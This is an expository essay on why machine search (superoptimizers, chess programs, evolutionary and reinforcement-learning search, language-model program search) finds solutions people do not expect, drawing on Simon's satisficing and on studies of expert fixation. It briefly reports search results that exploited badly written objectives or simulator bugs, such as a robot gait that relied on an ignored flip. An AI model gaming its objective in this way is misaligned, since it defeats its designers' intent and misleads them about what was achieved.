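# Why machine search produces solutions that human designers do not expect

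## What machine search is and what counts as an unexpected solution

In machine search, a computer program solves a problem by producing possible solutions, scoring them and keeping the best. Engineers use it to design antennas and circuits, and programmers use it to shorten code. Much of artificial intelligence is also search. Training a program to play Go, for example, means looking through possible ways of playing for one that wins. People who run these searches often get results they did not foresee, such as a Go move that no professional would have played. There are several explanations for this, and people tend to confuse them with one another.

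Any search of this kind has four parts. The search space is the set of all candidate solutions the search could produce. A method of generating candidates determines which ones the program examines and in what order. An evaluator, which may be a program, a simulator, a game or a physical test, scores each candidate by a written rule called the objective, and the aim is to make that score as high (or as low) as possible. A stopping rule determines when the search ends.

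People choose all four parts before the run begins, but they do not choose the result. In *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, the design researcher Kazakçı (2014) illustrates this with linear programming, where the task is to maximise a weighted sum z·x subject to the constraints Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. The answer will be a list of non-negative numbers that satisfies Ax ≤ b, but nobody knows which list until the algorithm has run. Kazakçı considers it a shortcoming that such a search can never change the type of answer it looks for. This limit also means that even a strange-looking result belongs to a space that somebody defined.

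### Families of search

Exhaustive search generates every candidate in turn. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that looks for the shortest piece of machine code that computes a given function. Its search space is every sequence of instructions from a chosen subset of a processor's instruction set. The program generates all sequences of length one, then length two, and so on. The evaluator runs each sequence on a set of test inputs and compares the outputs with those of the original program. The search halts at the first match, which is the shortest because all shorter sequences have already failed.

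One of Massalin's test cases was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Programmers usually write it with comparisons and jumps, in eight instructions, or six if they are clever. The search found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps. The code doubles the number, which pushes its sign bit into a one-bit store called the carry flag. It then subtracts a second register from itself and subtracts the carry, leaving −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise. Negating the doubled number sets the carry again unless the number was zero, and the last instruction doubles the second register and adds the carry. That gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive one. Because the search tries every program, the work grows exponentially with program length. At 50,000 programs a second,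 Massalin's machine needed several hours to reach twelve instructions.

Chess has too many variations for a machine to check them all. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for one move by each side and 10^120 variations over a game of 40 moves. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Game-tree search therefore generates all legal moves, all replies to them, all replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. The evaluator then estimates how good each position at that depth is. Shannon's version counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent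 will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. If White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, White plays the move that leads to +1. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million possible moves a second, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

Evolutionary search generates candidates by a method borrowed from biology. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program keeps a population of candidates as data structures in memory, copies them with random changes, and lets the higher-scoring ones leave more offspring. The objective in evolutionary search is called the fitness function. For a walking robot, it might be the distance the robot covers before it falls. The experimenter ends the run after some number of generations,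 or earlier if the score is already satisfactory.

In reinforcement learning the candidates are policies, which are rules that give an action for every situation. Modern systems store the policy in a neural network, so a candidate is one setting of a very large number of adjustable weights. The program generates new policies by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that brought more reward in the long run. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. The evaluator is the environment together with the reward rule. The stopping rule is usually the length of training, which was 40 days for AlphaGo Zero, one of DeepMind's Go programs.

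In the newest family of methods, a language model writes the candidates, which are usually programs. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the common scheme. A database holds every candidate so far with its score. At each step, the system gives the model one or more parents from the database, an instruction for changing them (such as polishing a detail or restructuring the whole design), and sometimes a few other candidates as inspiration. The model writes a new program, the evaluator returns a score and any logs, and the system adds the result to the database. After a fixed number of steps, the system returns the best entry as the answer.

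In this family, the search space formally contains every program that will run, but according to *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026), the language model implicitly confines the search to programs that fit its learned pattern of a plausible algorithm. The stopping rule is often arbitrary. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) reports that researchers who compare such systems usually launch one independent run, sometimes up to three, for a fixed number of iterations, a budget "chosen by habit". A longer or a second run might have produced a different solution.

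Only exhaustive search examines every possible solution. The other methods leave most of the space unexamined or cut their calculations short, so they depend on heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first or what to skip that may be wrong. These methods return a best known solution, meaning the best found so far, which has not been proven optimal.

### Three senses of "unexpected"

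Lehman and colleagues define surprise as "observing an outcome that significantly differs from expectations", whether those expectations come from intuition, past experience or theory. They stress that surprise describes the experimenter's state of mind. The definition covers three different situations.

In the mildest sense of "unexpected", the designer did not predict this particular solution. That is true of almost any search worth running, since a designer who could write down the answer would not need the search. The solution may still be familiar. Dharna and colleagues recount experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does. Agents that learned independently betrayed each other continually. Agents trained with a method called LOLA, which takes into account how the opponent will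 learn, settled on tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates at first and betrays only if the other player does. This surprised the researchers, but game theorists had known the strategy for decades.

A solution can also be unexpected because it departs from what experts do and teach, regardless of what its designer predicted. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth line, and some people watching thought the operator had misplaced the stone. This sense of "unexpected" is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can compare the solution with textbooks and game records.

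In the strongest sense, a solution is unexpected when experts had thought it impossible. Lehman and colleagues describe a team that wanted a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep walking after damage to a leg. Their program searched for the fastest gait for every combination of the percentages of time that each foot touched the ground. One combination had all six feet at zero percent, and the team assumed that no gait could achieve it. The search found one in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip itself did not count against the robot. Dharna and colleagues mention physics experiments, including some in quantum optics, that automated searches proposed and that people first dismissed as impossible but later validated.

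The boundaries between kinds of unexpected solution are not sharp. In another of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, digital organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. The experimenters expected even the best organism to overshoot by one step and incur a small penalty. In one run, an organism got a perfect score because it had evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. This was probably unexpected partly because the experimenters thought a perfect score was impossible and partly because counting had not occurred to them.

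The three senses of "unexpected" need different explanations. The size of the search space may be enough to explain why nobody predicted a solution. If the solution departs from expert practice, we need to explain why experts were doing something else. If people believed the solution was impossible, we need to explain why they held that mistaken belief.

The stories are good evidence that all three kinds of surprise occur, even to specialists, but they don't show how often, because they were picked by hand. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes after a call that brought in 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues selected 26. People have little reason to submit a run that returned what they expected. An unexpected solution also isn't always a good one, since some of the collected results only exploited a badly written objective or a bug in the simulator. Readers may also underrate the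 surprises, because, as Lehman and colleagues warn, people overestimate after the fact how predictable an event was. Elbow-walking, for example, looks obvious once someone has described it.

### Scherer's explanation

The law article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer 2016) discusses whether anyone can foresee what an AI system will do, and attributes such surprises to computing power combined with freedom from human cognitive biases. Its examples are chess programs, whose moves can go against the basic precepts of human strategy, and C-Path, a program whose analysis of breast cancer samples contradicted prevailing medical opinion. People would call such results creative if a person had produced them, but Scherer calls the creativity "something of an illusion".

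He relies here on the statistician Nate Silver, who had written about a chess computer's unusual moves in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Silver thought "creative" was probably the wrong word. The computer found the moves more "through the brute force of its calculation speed", and it also had the advantage of lacking "hang-ups about the right way to play chess". A human player would have needed creativity, and some confidence, to see past the conventional view.

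Scherer's account contains several claims that can be true or false independently. The simplest is that a computer can examine far more candidates than a person in the same time, including some that no person has considered. People with limited time cannot analyse most of the information in front of them, so they often satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If the number of candidates examined is the full explanation, a machine that examines far fewer should return much more ordinary solutions, and a person with enough patience should eventually find the odd ones.

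The claim about preconceptions is separate, because it could hold even if a person and a machine examined the same number of candidates. Scherer writes that AI systems are not inherently limited by the preconceived notions, rules of thumb and conventional wisdom on which most people rely. They can therefore arrive at solutions that people never considered, or that people considered and rejected for something more intuitively appealing. The number of candidates explains little about the rejected solutions, since someone had already considered the right option. Testing this claim requires examining the particular program, because its generator or evaluator can contain human rules of thumb. Shannon based the terms of his chess evaluator on the maxims of good play, and a language model that proposes programs has learned from what people wrote.

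Whether the creativity is an "illusion" depends on the definition of creativity. Silver and Scherer judge creativity by the process, so for them a strange move doesn't make fast calculation creative. Lehman and colleagues use what they call the standard definition, under which an invention is creative if it is both original and effective. This definition judges the product, and the elbow-walking gait meets it. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how a search ran and still disagree about whether it was creative. Evidence can test only the causal part of the claim, that speed and freedom from bias are enough to produce the results.

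Scherer's remaining claim is that a machine may be able to produce an optimal solution where a person would settle for a satisfactory one, provided the universe of possibilities is "sufficiently compact". His examples are Connect Four and checkers on the ordinary eight-by-eight board. He does not say how compact the universe must be, though Massalin's twelve instructions and Shannon's 10^120 variations give some idea of how quickly a space can become too large to search completely. In a footnote, Scherer limits all this to problems that someone can formalise and reduce to computer code.

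## Simon's account of satisficing: people stop at the first good enough option

Scherer took the word "satisfice" from Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and one of the first artificial intelligence researchers. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued against the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option, can calculate the outcome of each, and picks the best. He set out to replace this figure with a chooser whose information and computing power are as limited as those of real people.

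### The 1955 model

The model starts with the set of all alternatives open to the chooser, who considers only some of them. Each alternative leads to one or more possible outcomes, and a pay-off function gives every outcome a value. In machine search, the full set of alternatives is called the search space and the pay-off function is called the objective.

Economic man considers every alternative and picks the one with the highest pay-off, or the highest expected pay-off if the outcomes are uncertain. Simon objected to how much this requires of the chooser, who must value every outcome, be able to rank any two of them, and anticipate everything that happens. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He admitted that his own account rested on everyday observation, and he left the experiments to others.

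Simon's main simplification is a pay-off function with only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable. Any offer at or above that price counts as 1 and anything lower as 0. Simon calls this boundary the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology.

The two-valued function scores $25,000 and $16,000 both as 1, even though $25,000 is better. Simon argued that the seller may never face that choice, because offers tend to arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The function can also be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less to the seller than the one before. It also simplifies choices in which several things matter. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a better climate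 is worth.

When pay-offs are only satisfactory or unsatisfactory, the chooser can work backwards. They first identify the satisfactory outcomes, then look for an alternative that can lead only to those. This saves effort because they need to investigate only the alternatives that seem likely to produce such outcomes.

Simon thought that chess players do something similar in the middle of a game. White has in mind some positions that are clearly won, and picks a move that might lead to one of them. White then checks Black's possible replies, and tries another move if one of them would spoil the plan. White doesn't need a fine scale for comparing positions, only the ability to notice when a position has changed from won to drawn or lost.

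Simon tried this procedure on two middle-game positions. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10^24 legal variations. (Shannon's figure of about 30 legal moves in a position gives nearly the same answer, since 30^16 is roughly 4 × 10^23.) With the procedure, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. This was a rough trial, and Simon did not report how good the resulting moves were. Stopping early also accounts for only part of the saving, because White already needs some feeling for the position to pick moves worth checking. But later research supports the figure. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon drew on the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess players and reported that experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. They also form an expectation of what the position should yield, and stop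 when a move is good enough by that standard.

In Simon's 1955 model, the aspiration level rises when the chooser finds satisfactory alternatives easily and falls when they are hard to find. For example, a seller might start with a high price and gradually adjust it after seeing what buyers offer. When no alternative is satisfactory, the level can fall until one is, or the chooser can keep the level where it is and consider new alternatives. Simon called a chooser persistent if it mostly responds in the second way.

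These adjustments make the model more realistic but harder to test. In *Simon's bounded rationality*, a review of the paper and its influence, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) point out that there is still no generally accepted theory of how aspiration levels change. Without one, someone explaining a choice after the fact can usually find an aspiration level that fits it.

### Why the order of examination matters

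A satisficer takes the first alternative that is good enough, so the choice depends on the order in which alternatives are examined. When someone sells a house, that order depends on when buyers turn up, but in most other problems the chooser determines it. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Simon wrote that if there are several such moves, it is very hard to predict which one the player will choose, because "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined".

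For example, suppose a search space contains 10,000 designs, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a designer accepts the first one that scores at least 0.95. About 500 designs meet that threshold. If the designer examines the designs in random order, they will stop after about 20 on average, with a design that scores about 0.975 on average. The best design scores almost exactly 1, but the designer has only a 1 in 500 chance of choosing it.

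Two designers who search independently in random order will pick the same design only one time in 500. A higher aspiration level makes them agree more often, but at a steep price in work:

| Stopping rule | Designs that pass | Designs examined, on average | Average score accepted | Chance that two independent searchers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design at 0.95 or above | 500 | 20 | 0.975 | 1 in 500 |
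| First design at 0.99 or above | 100 | 99 | 0.995 | 1 in 100 |
| First design at 0.999 or above | 10 | 909 | 0.9995 | 1 in 10 |
| Examine everything, take the best | 1 | 10,000 | about 1 | certain |

Now suppose that the two designers still accept anything at 0.95 but go through the designs in the same order. They will always choose the same design, and so would a hundred designers. An outsider might conclude that it was the best design, or the only sensible one, even though 499 others would also have satisfied them.

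Designers can overlook the same options even if they don't examine them in exactly the same order. Suppose that all designers begin with the same 1,000 familiar designs, that each designer examines them in a random order, and that 50 of them are acceptable. Two designers will pick the same design only one time in 50, but every designer will pick a familiar one. The 450 or so acceptable designs outside this set will never be picked.

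A machine given the same problem and aspiration level, but searching in random order, also stops after about 20 designs. Nine times in ten, it returns a design from outside the familiar thousand, though on average this design is no better than the human ones. The number of candidates examined, which is the first part of Scherer's explanation, therefore can't explain why the machine's result is unusual here.

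Satisficing can explain why a person's choice is not the best available, but not why human experts tend to agree with one another or why a machine differs from all of them. To explain those, we also need to know what determines the order in which people examine options, which is largely their experience.

The example assumes that familiar designs are no better than unfamiliar ones. In an old field, the familiar designs may well be better, because earlier designers kept what worked. A machine that searched at random would then take longer than a person to find an acceptable design, and people would have good reason to start with familiar designs.

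### Machines satisfice too

Computer programs can also stop at the first good enough option. In 1958, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw described a chess program they had written that examined moves one at a time and played the first that reached a set level of acceptability. An evolutionary search also satisfices if it ends once the score is satisfactory.

Massalin's search for short machine code also stops at the first candidate that passes its tests, and it finds the shortest program only because it examines candidates in order of length. If it examined them in random order, it would return an arbitrary working program, probably a much longer one.

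Some programs that appear to optimise are in fact satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways of handling a problem too hard to solve exactly. One is to keep the realistic version of the problem and accept a satisfactory solution. The other is to simplify the problem until someone can calculate the optimum, and then use that optimum in the real world. Simon counted both as satisficing, because the second method also gives something up, namely an accurate description of the problem. He thought neither was better in general.

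His example came from his own work on factories. A company facing uncertain demand can hold stocks to keep production and employment steady, but stocks cost money. Finding the best balance means planning over many periods, which often took too much computation. Simon and his colleagues assumed that all the costs were quadratic, so that each cost grows with the square of a quantity such as the gap between actual and desired stock. Under that assumption the optimal rule is a simple linear formula, and the company needs to know only the expected value of future sales, not their whole probability distribution. The formula is optimal if costs are quadratic, but at best satisfactory for an actual factory.

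Shannon's chess program fits this description. It picks the highest-scoring move, but in a simplified game that ends after a few moves and is scored by counting the pieces. Any search that uses a simulator also works on a simplified problem, and what the simulator leaves out can matter a good deal. So when a machine returns an optimum and a person returns something good enough, the person may have satisficed by stopping early, and the machine's designers by simplifying the problem. The two solutions are then likely to differ even if neither the person nor the machine made a mistake.

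### Testing satisficing with sums of money

People's final choices alone cannot show whether they search this way. If they can examine the options in a different order each time, some order could explain any pattern of choices as satisficing. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, therefore proposed recording how a person's provisional choice changes while they are still thinking.

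Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested Simon's account with students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money, written out in words as a sum with either three or seven additions and subtractions. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options. The average amount was about $4 and the maximum $35, and the students received what they had chosen in two randomly drawn rounds. Everybody prefers more money, so the best option was the largest amount, but finding it took effort.

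In the simplest version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and fell short of the maximum by an average of $3.12 a round, or 17%. They missed it 7% of the time when the screen showed ten short sums and 65% of the time when it showed forty long ones.

The main version had 76 students, who could change their selection at any time within two minutes. Only the selection they held at a random moment counted, and they learned which moment only afterwards, so they had a reason to keep the best option found so far selected. If people evaluate options one by one and keep the best, every switch should be to a larger amount. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine in ten switches were.

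Caplin and colleagues then estimated the aspiration level for each kind of screen, the amount above which students tended to stop and below which they tended to continue. For short sums, it was $9.54 with 10 options, $11.18 with 20 and $15.54 with 40. For long sums, it was $6.36, $9.95 and $10.84. A fixed level for each kind of screen accounted for about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with short sums and about 78% with long ones. A student who stopped at random would match it half the time.

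Two rival explanations fit the results less well. Students who found a large amount at once stopped quickly, which they would not have done if they had been searching for a fixed time. The other explanation, that students looked at every option but made arithmetic mistakes, would require very large mistakes to produce the observed choices. Even with mistakes that large, it predicted that students would miss the best option 44% of the time on the hardest screens, while they actually missed it 81% of the time.

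This is fairly strong evidence that people satisfice when they choose from a list. The percentages probably overstate the fit somewhat, because Caplin and colleagues estimated the levels from the same decisions they used to measure it. They had also excluded eight students whose switches did not look like one-by-one search. Choosing a sum is also very different from designing an antenna, because the students had all the options on the screen, whereas a designer has to think of them first.

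In the main version of the experiment, 53% of the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best amount was near the bottom. In a further experiment with sums of varying length, 14 students worked downwards and 11 went from simple sums to complex ones, with eight doing both. The instructions had told them that neither position nor complexity was related to value. People can therefore examine options in a shared order that does not help them find good ones.

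Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they made choices under time pressure. The subjects were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, but they looked at some regions of the display more often than others, which biased their choices. The subjects' rule for when to stop looking combined features of satisficing and optimal search.

### Is stopping early a mistake?

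Economists have long objected that a satisficer may be optimising. Search takes time and effort, and if these are counted, the best policy is to stop when the likely gain from another look is not worth the extra time and effort. The economist George Stigler made this argument in 1961 about people shopping for a used car. Giarlotta and Petralia mention it as one possible reason economists took so long to build on Simon's work, since counting time and effort turns the problem back into ordinary maximisation.

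Simon worked out the optimal policy for the house seller in an appendix. The seller should accept any offer above the amount they can expect to get by waiting. In an invented example, one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on the second day they should accept anything above $15,000. Half the time they will get such an offer, worth $17,500 on average, and otherwise they wait and average $15,000. Waiting on the first day is therefore worth $16,250 on average. The best policy is a series of aspiration levels, $16,250 on the first day and $15,000 on the second, with any offer accepted on the third.

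Caplin and colleagues give a general formula for search with costs. The optimal aspiration level u is the solution of

∫ (z − u) dF(z) = κ/q,

where the integral runs over all scores z above u. F is the distribution of scores, κ is the cost of examining an option for one period, and q is the chance that one period is enough to learn its score. The left side is the expected improvement from one more option for somebody who already holds an option worth u.

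For the 10,000 designs, if one period is always enough, the formula becomes (1 − u)²/2 = κ. An aspiration level of 0.95 is then optimal if each examination deducts 0.00125 from the score. The 20 or so examinations deduct about 0.025 in total, which reduces the average score from 0.975 to 0.95. Examining all 10,000 designs would deduct 12.5, for a design worth 1. If the deduction is a thousandth as large for a machine, its optimal level rises to about 0.998, and it examines around 600 designs before it stops. On this view, the designer and the machine follow the same rule and differ only in the size of the deduction for each examination.

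Stopping early can reasonably be defended as optimising once the costs of search are counted, and for some purposes it may not matter whether people optimise or satisfice. Simon accepted that aspiration levels that adapt to experience might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs. He objected that nobody could carry out the calculation, because the chooser would have to estimate both the cost of another look and its likely return in a situation that was already too complicated. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, argue that this kind of optimising can demand more of people than optimising that ignores search costs, since they must foresee what further search would bring, what it would cost and which opportunities they would lose meanwhile.

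The experiment with sums gives Simon's account some support. Under the formula, the optimal level depends on the distribution of amounts and the effort of checking an option, but not on the number of options. Yet the students set higher levels when the screen showed more options. In the two-minute version, the level should also have fallen over time, because later selections were less and less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found no good evidence that it did. The students did set lower levels when the sums were longer and took more effort to check, as the formula predicts. They seem to have followed a rule of thumb that responds only roughly to that effort.

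Accounting for search costs also doesn't remove the effect of search order. Two designers with the same search costs and the same optimal threshold for stopping can still pick different designs if they examine the options in different orders.

### Simple rules that suit their surroundings

Stopping early can also be sensible for someone who doesn't know how much effort further searching would take. In a 1956 companion to his first paper, Simon asked how simple the mechanisms of choice could be and still produce the broad features of adaptive behaviour. *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012) quotes his later summary of the answer, which was that relatively simple mechanisms could let an organism with several needs survive in an uncertain environment. Simon added that natural selection only requires survivors to be fitter than their competitors, so "it postulates satisficing, not optimizing".

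Todd and Gigerenzer develop Simon's account into what they call ecological rationality. They start from his comparison of rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's computing ability as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. A heuristic that looks crude by itself may work very well if it fits the environment where people use it.

One of their examples is about setting an aspiration level without knowing what is available. In a well-known puzzle, an employer interviews job applicants in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the single best one. The optimal policy is to reject the first 37% and then take the next applicant who is better than all of those. This policy picks the best applicant only 37% of the time, and the employer sees 74% of the applicants on average.

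Few real choices are so strict. If anybody in the top tenth will do, the employer can pass over just the first dozen applicants and take the next one who beats them all. With 100 to 1,000 applicants, this "try a dozen" rule has a better than 80% chance of finding somebody in the top tenth. It would also work on the 10,000 designs. The best of the first twelve scores about 0.92 on average, and the next design to beat it averages about 0.96. That is nearly as good as the result with an aspiration level of 0.95, and the designer doesn't need to know in advance how the scores are distributed.

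People seem to use rules of this kind. Todd and Gigerenzer report an experiment by Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport in which 25 people searched through sequences of 80 values. One possible rule is to let a certain number of values pass and then take the next one that is better than all the earlier ones. This rule described the behaviour of 21 of the 25 people at least as well as two alternative rules did, but it matched only 41% to 74% of their decisions.

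Using less information can even improve accuracy. On 20 real-world data sets, simple heuristics for judging which of two things scores higher used about a third as many cues as standard statistical methods. The heuristics were almost as accurate as those methods, and were better at predicting new cases because the standard methods had partly fitted noise.

A stopping rule that suits one environment can fail when the environment changes. Todd and Gigerenzer point out that "try a dozen" is a bad rule when the options get worse over time, as they may late in an animal's breeding season, because nothing new is likely to beat the first dozen. The effort needed to test each option can also change. An engineer who has to build and test every prototype by hand does well to stop at the first good one, but doing the same with a simulator that can test thousands of designs overnight leaves most of its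 capacity unused.

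## How experience narrows what human designers consider

Simon complained in 1955 that nobody had a theory of the order in which people examine alternatives. Psychologists have since developed much of such a theory, mostly by studying chess players, whose official ratings make their skill easy to measure.

### Patterns and the moves that come with them

De Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters considered 100 branches at most. They did not look at many more moves than good club players, or much further ahead, but the few moves they considered were better.

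A memory experiment suggests how chess masters find their moves. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a strong club player eight and a beginner four. When the pieces stood at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the beginner. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembering each group as a single item. Chase and Simon tested only three people. Later experiments with more players confirmed the masters' large advantage on real positions, but also found a small one on random boards.

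Simon estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns, which is about as many as the words an educated reader recognises. Other estimates ranged from 10,000 to 100,000. A master associates many of these patterns with a plan or a move, and so has something to examine before calculating anything.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reviews several theories of why some patterns come to mind sooner than others. In all of them, the solution a person has met more often has the advantage. One theory treats remembering as a race between stored examples. Suppose a chess player has seen one solution in 50 similar positions and another in two. If each of the 52 memories is equally likely to surface first, the player will think of the common solution first 96% of the time, even if the rare one is better.

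People who generate design ideas seem to follow a similar order. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) reports that people regularly produce the most accessible ideas first and then search for more distant ones. In one of the paper's own experiments, people produced fewer but more novel ideas as the session went on. A designer who stops at the first acceptable idea may never reach the more distant ones.

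### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

Experiments on the Einstellung effect, named after the German word for a mental set, suggest that people often examine later options less carefully than the first. This makes the order in which they consider options matter more.

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people problems about measuring water with three jars. In one problem, they had to measure out 100 units with jars that held 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After five problems that all worked this way, people got problems that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Over 80% of the participants missed the shorter method. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, such as measuring 25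 with jars of 28, 76 and 3. 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the five practice problems.

Bilalić and colleagues repeated the test with chess players, who have far more experience than five puzzles can give. They showed 34 strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. The position allowed a smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which White sacrifices the queen so that a black piece blocks its own king's escape. The smothered mate takes five moves, but a less familiar sequence gives mate in three. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw almost the same position, with one black bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Another 24 players, who were weaker, saw only this second version.

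| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the three-move mate when the smothered mate was also possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | – |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

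All the strong players who had missed the shorter mate found it once the familiar one was removed, so they already knew enough to find it. When the familiar mate was available, candidate masters did only as well as average players who saw the problem without it. Across the groups, its presence lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap so wide that the weaker player almost never wins a game.

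All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who found the three-move mate took a median of 7 to 10 seconds, depending on their level. Those who didn't find it gave up after a median of 8 or 9 seconds, so stopping too soon doesn't explain the failures.

All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, which suggests that enough expertise removes the effect, but six is a small sample. The curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to all the results gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding it. If that estimate is right, all six would succeed only about 7% of the time. Still, the effect clearly weakens with expertise, which is evidence against the idea that experts become more rigid as they learn more. Experience gives a player both the familiar first idea and the alternatives, and the best players seem to know the less common alternatives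 well enough to recall them within a few seconds.

Experts also underestimate the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other strong players, who predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. In fact, 18% of masters and no candidate masters found it.

For *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded where players looked during the same task. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares and pieces of the one they had already found. In a later summary, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, the three researchers explain this as a loop in which the first idea draws attention to whatever fits it, and what the player then notices makes the idea look right. The effect continued even after the first solution was removed. Experts who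 saw only the version without the smothered mate solved it in 37 seconds, while comparable experts who had first struggled with the other version took 78.

People can therefore miss good options for a reason that Simon's model of stopping doesn't include. The players kept looking for something better and believed they were looking widely, but they mostly re-examined what they already had.

The effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, confirmed the bias in attention with their own eye-tracking experiment, but also tested positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts avoided the blunder and gradually turned their attention elsewhere. A familiar idea seems most likely to keep experts from finding a better one when it works, because they then have no reason to drop it.

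### Designers who have seen an example

Unlike chess problems, most design problems have no definite best answer. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith looked for a similar effect in engineering design. They asked students to sketch ideas for a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some students received only the written task, while others also saw a picture of an existing solution.

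Copying from a picture can be sensible, so Jansson and Smith chose examples with faults. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013), in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, reused the three tasks and explain that a designer who includes a useless feature probably did not choose it on its merits. The example coffee cup could leak. The measuring cup allowed only fixed steps, although the task called for continuously variable amounts. The bicycle rack made it very hard to mount a bike in the middle.

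The students who had seen the pictures repeated these features more often than the others did. Crilly and Cardoso (2017) recount in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* that this happened even when students were told to avoid particular features of the example. Jansson and Smith called the effect design fixation and also found it in experienced designers.

Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that attempts to repeat the result had largely failed, and they ran a new experiment to find out why. They tested designers from the original discipline and from others, and added a second example picture. Fixation appeared only when designers from the original discipline saw the original picture. They suggest that an example causes fixation when its working principle matches what the designer's discipline teaches. If so, the picture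 mostly strengthens an idea that training has already made easy to think of.

Perttula and Liikkanen raise a different doubt, about studies that measure fixation by how few kinds of idea people produce after seeing an example. If the example shows an obvious solution, only people who haven't seen it can list that solution as a new idea. Those who have seen it will then show less variety even if the example has no effect on how they think. This is a good objection to measuring fixation by variety, but it doesn't explain why people would copy a flaw in the example, such as a leak.

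Warnings have reduced this narrowing in some experiments but not in others. Jansson and Smith's warnings did not work. Luchins reduced his effect by about 55% in some groups by telling people not to be blind, and Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg eliminated design fixation in 2005 by telling people to avoid the example's faults. At least some of the narrowing therefore seems to be a habit that people can suspend if they know what to look out for.

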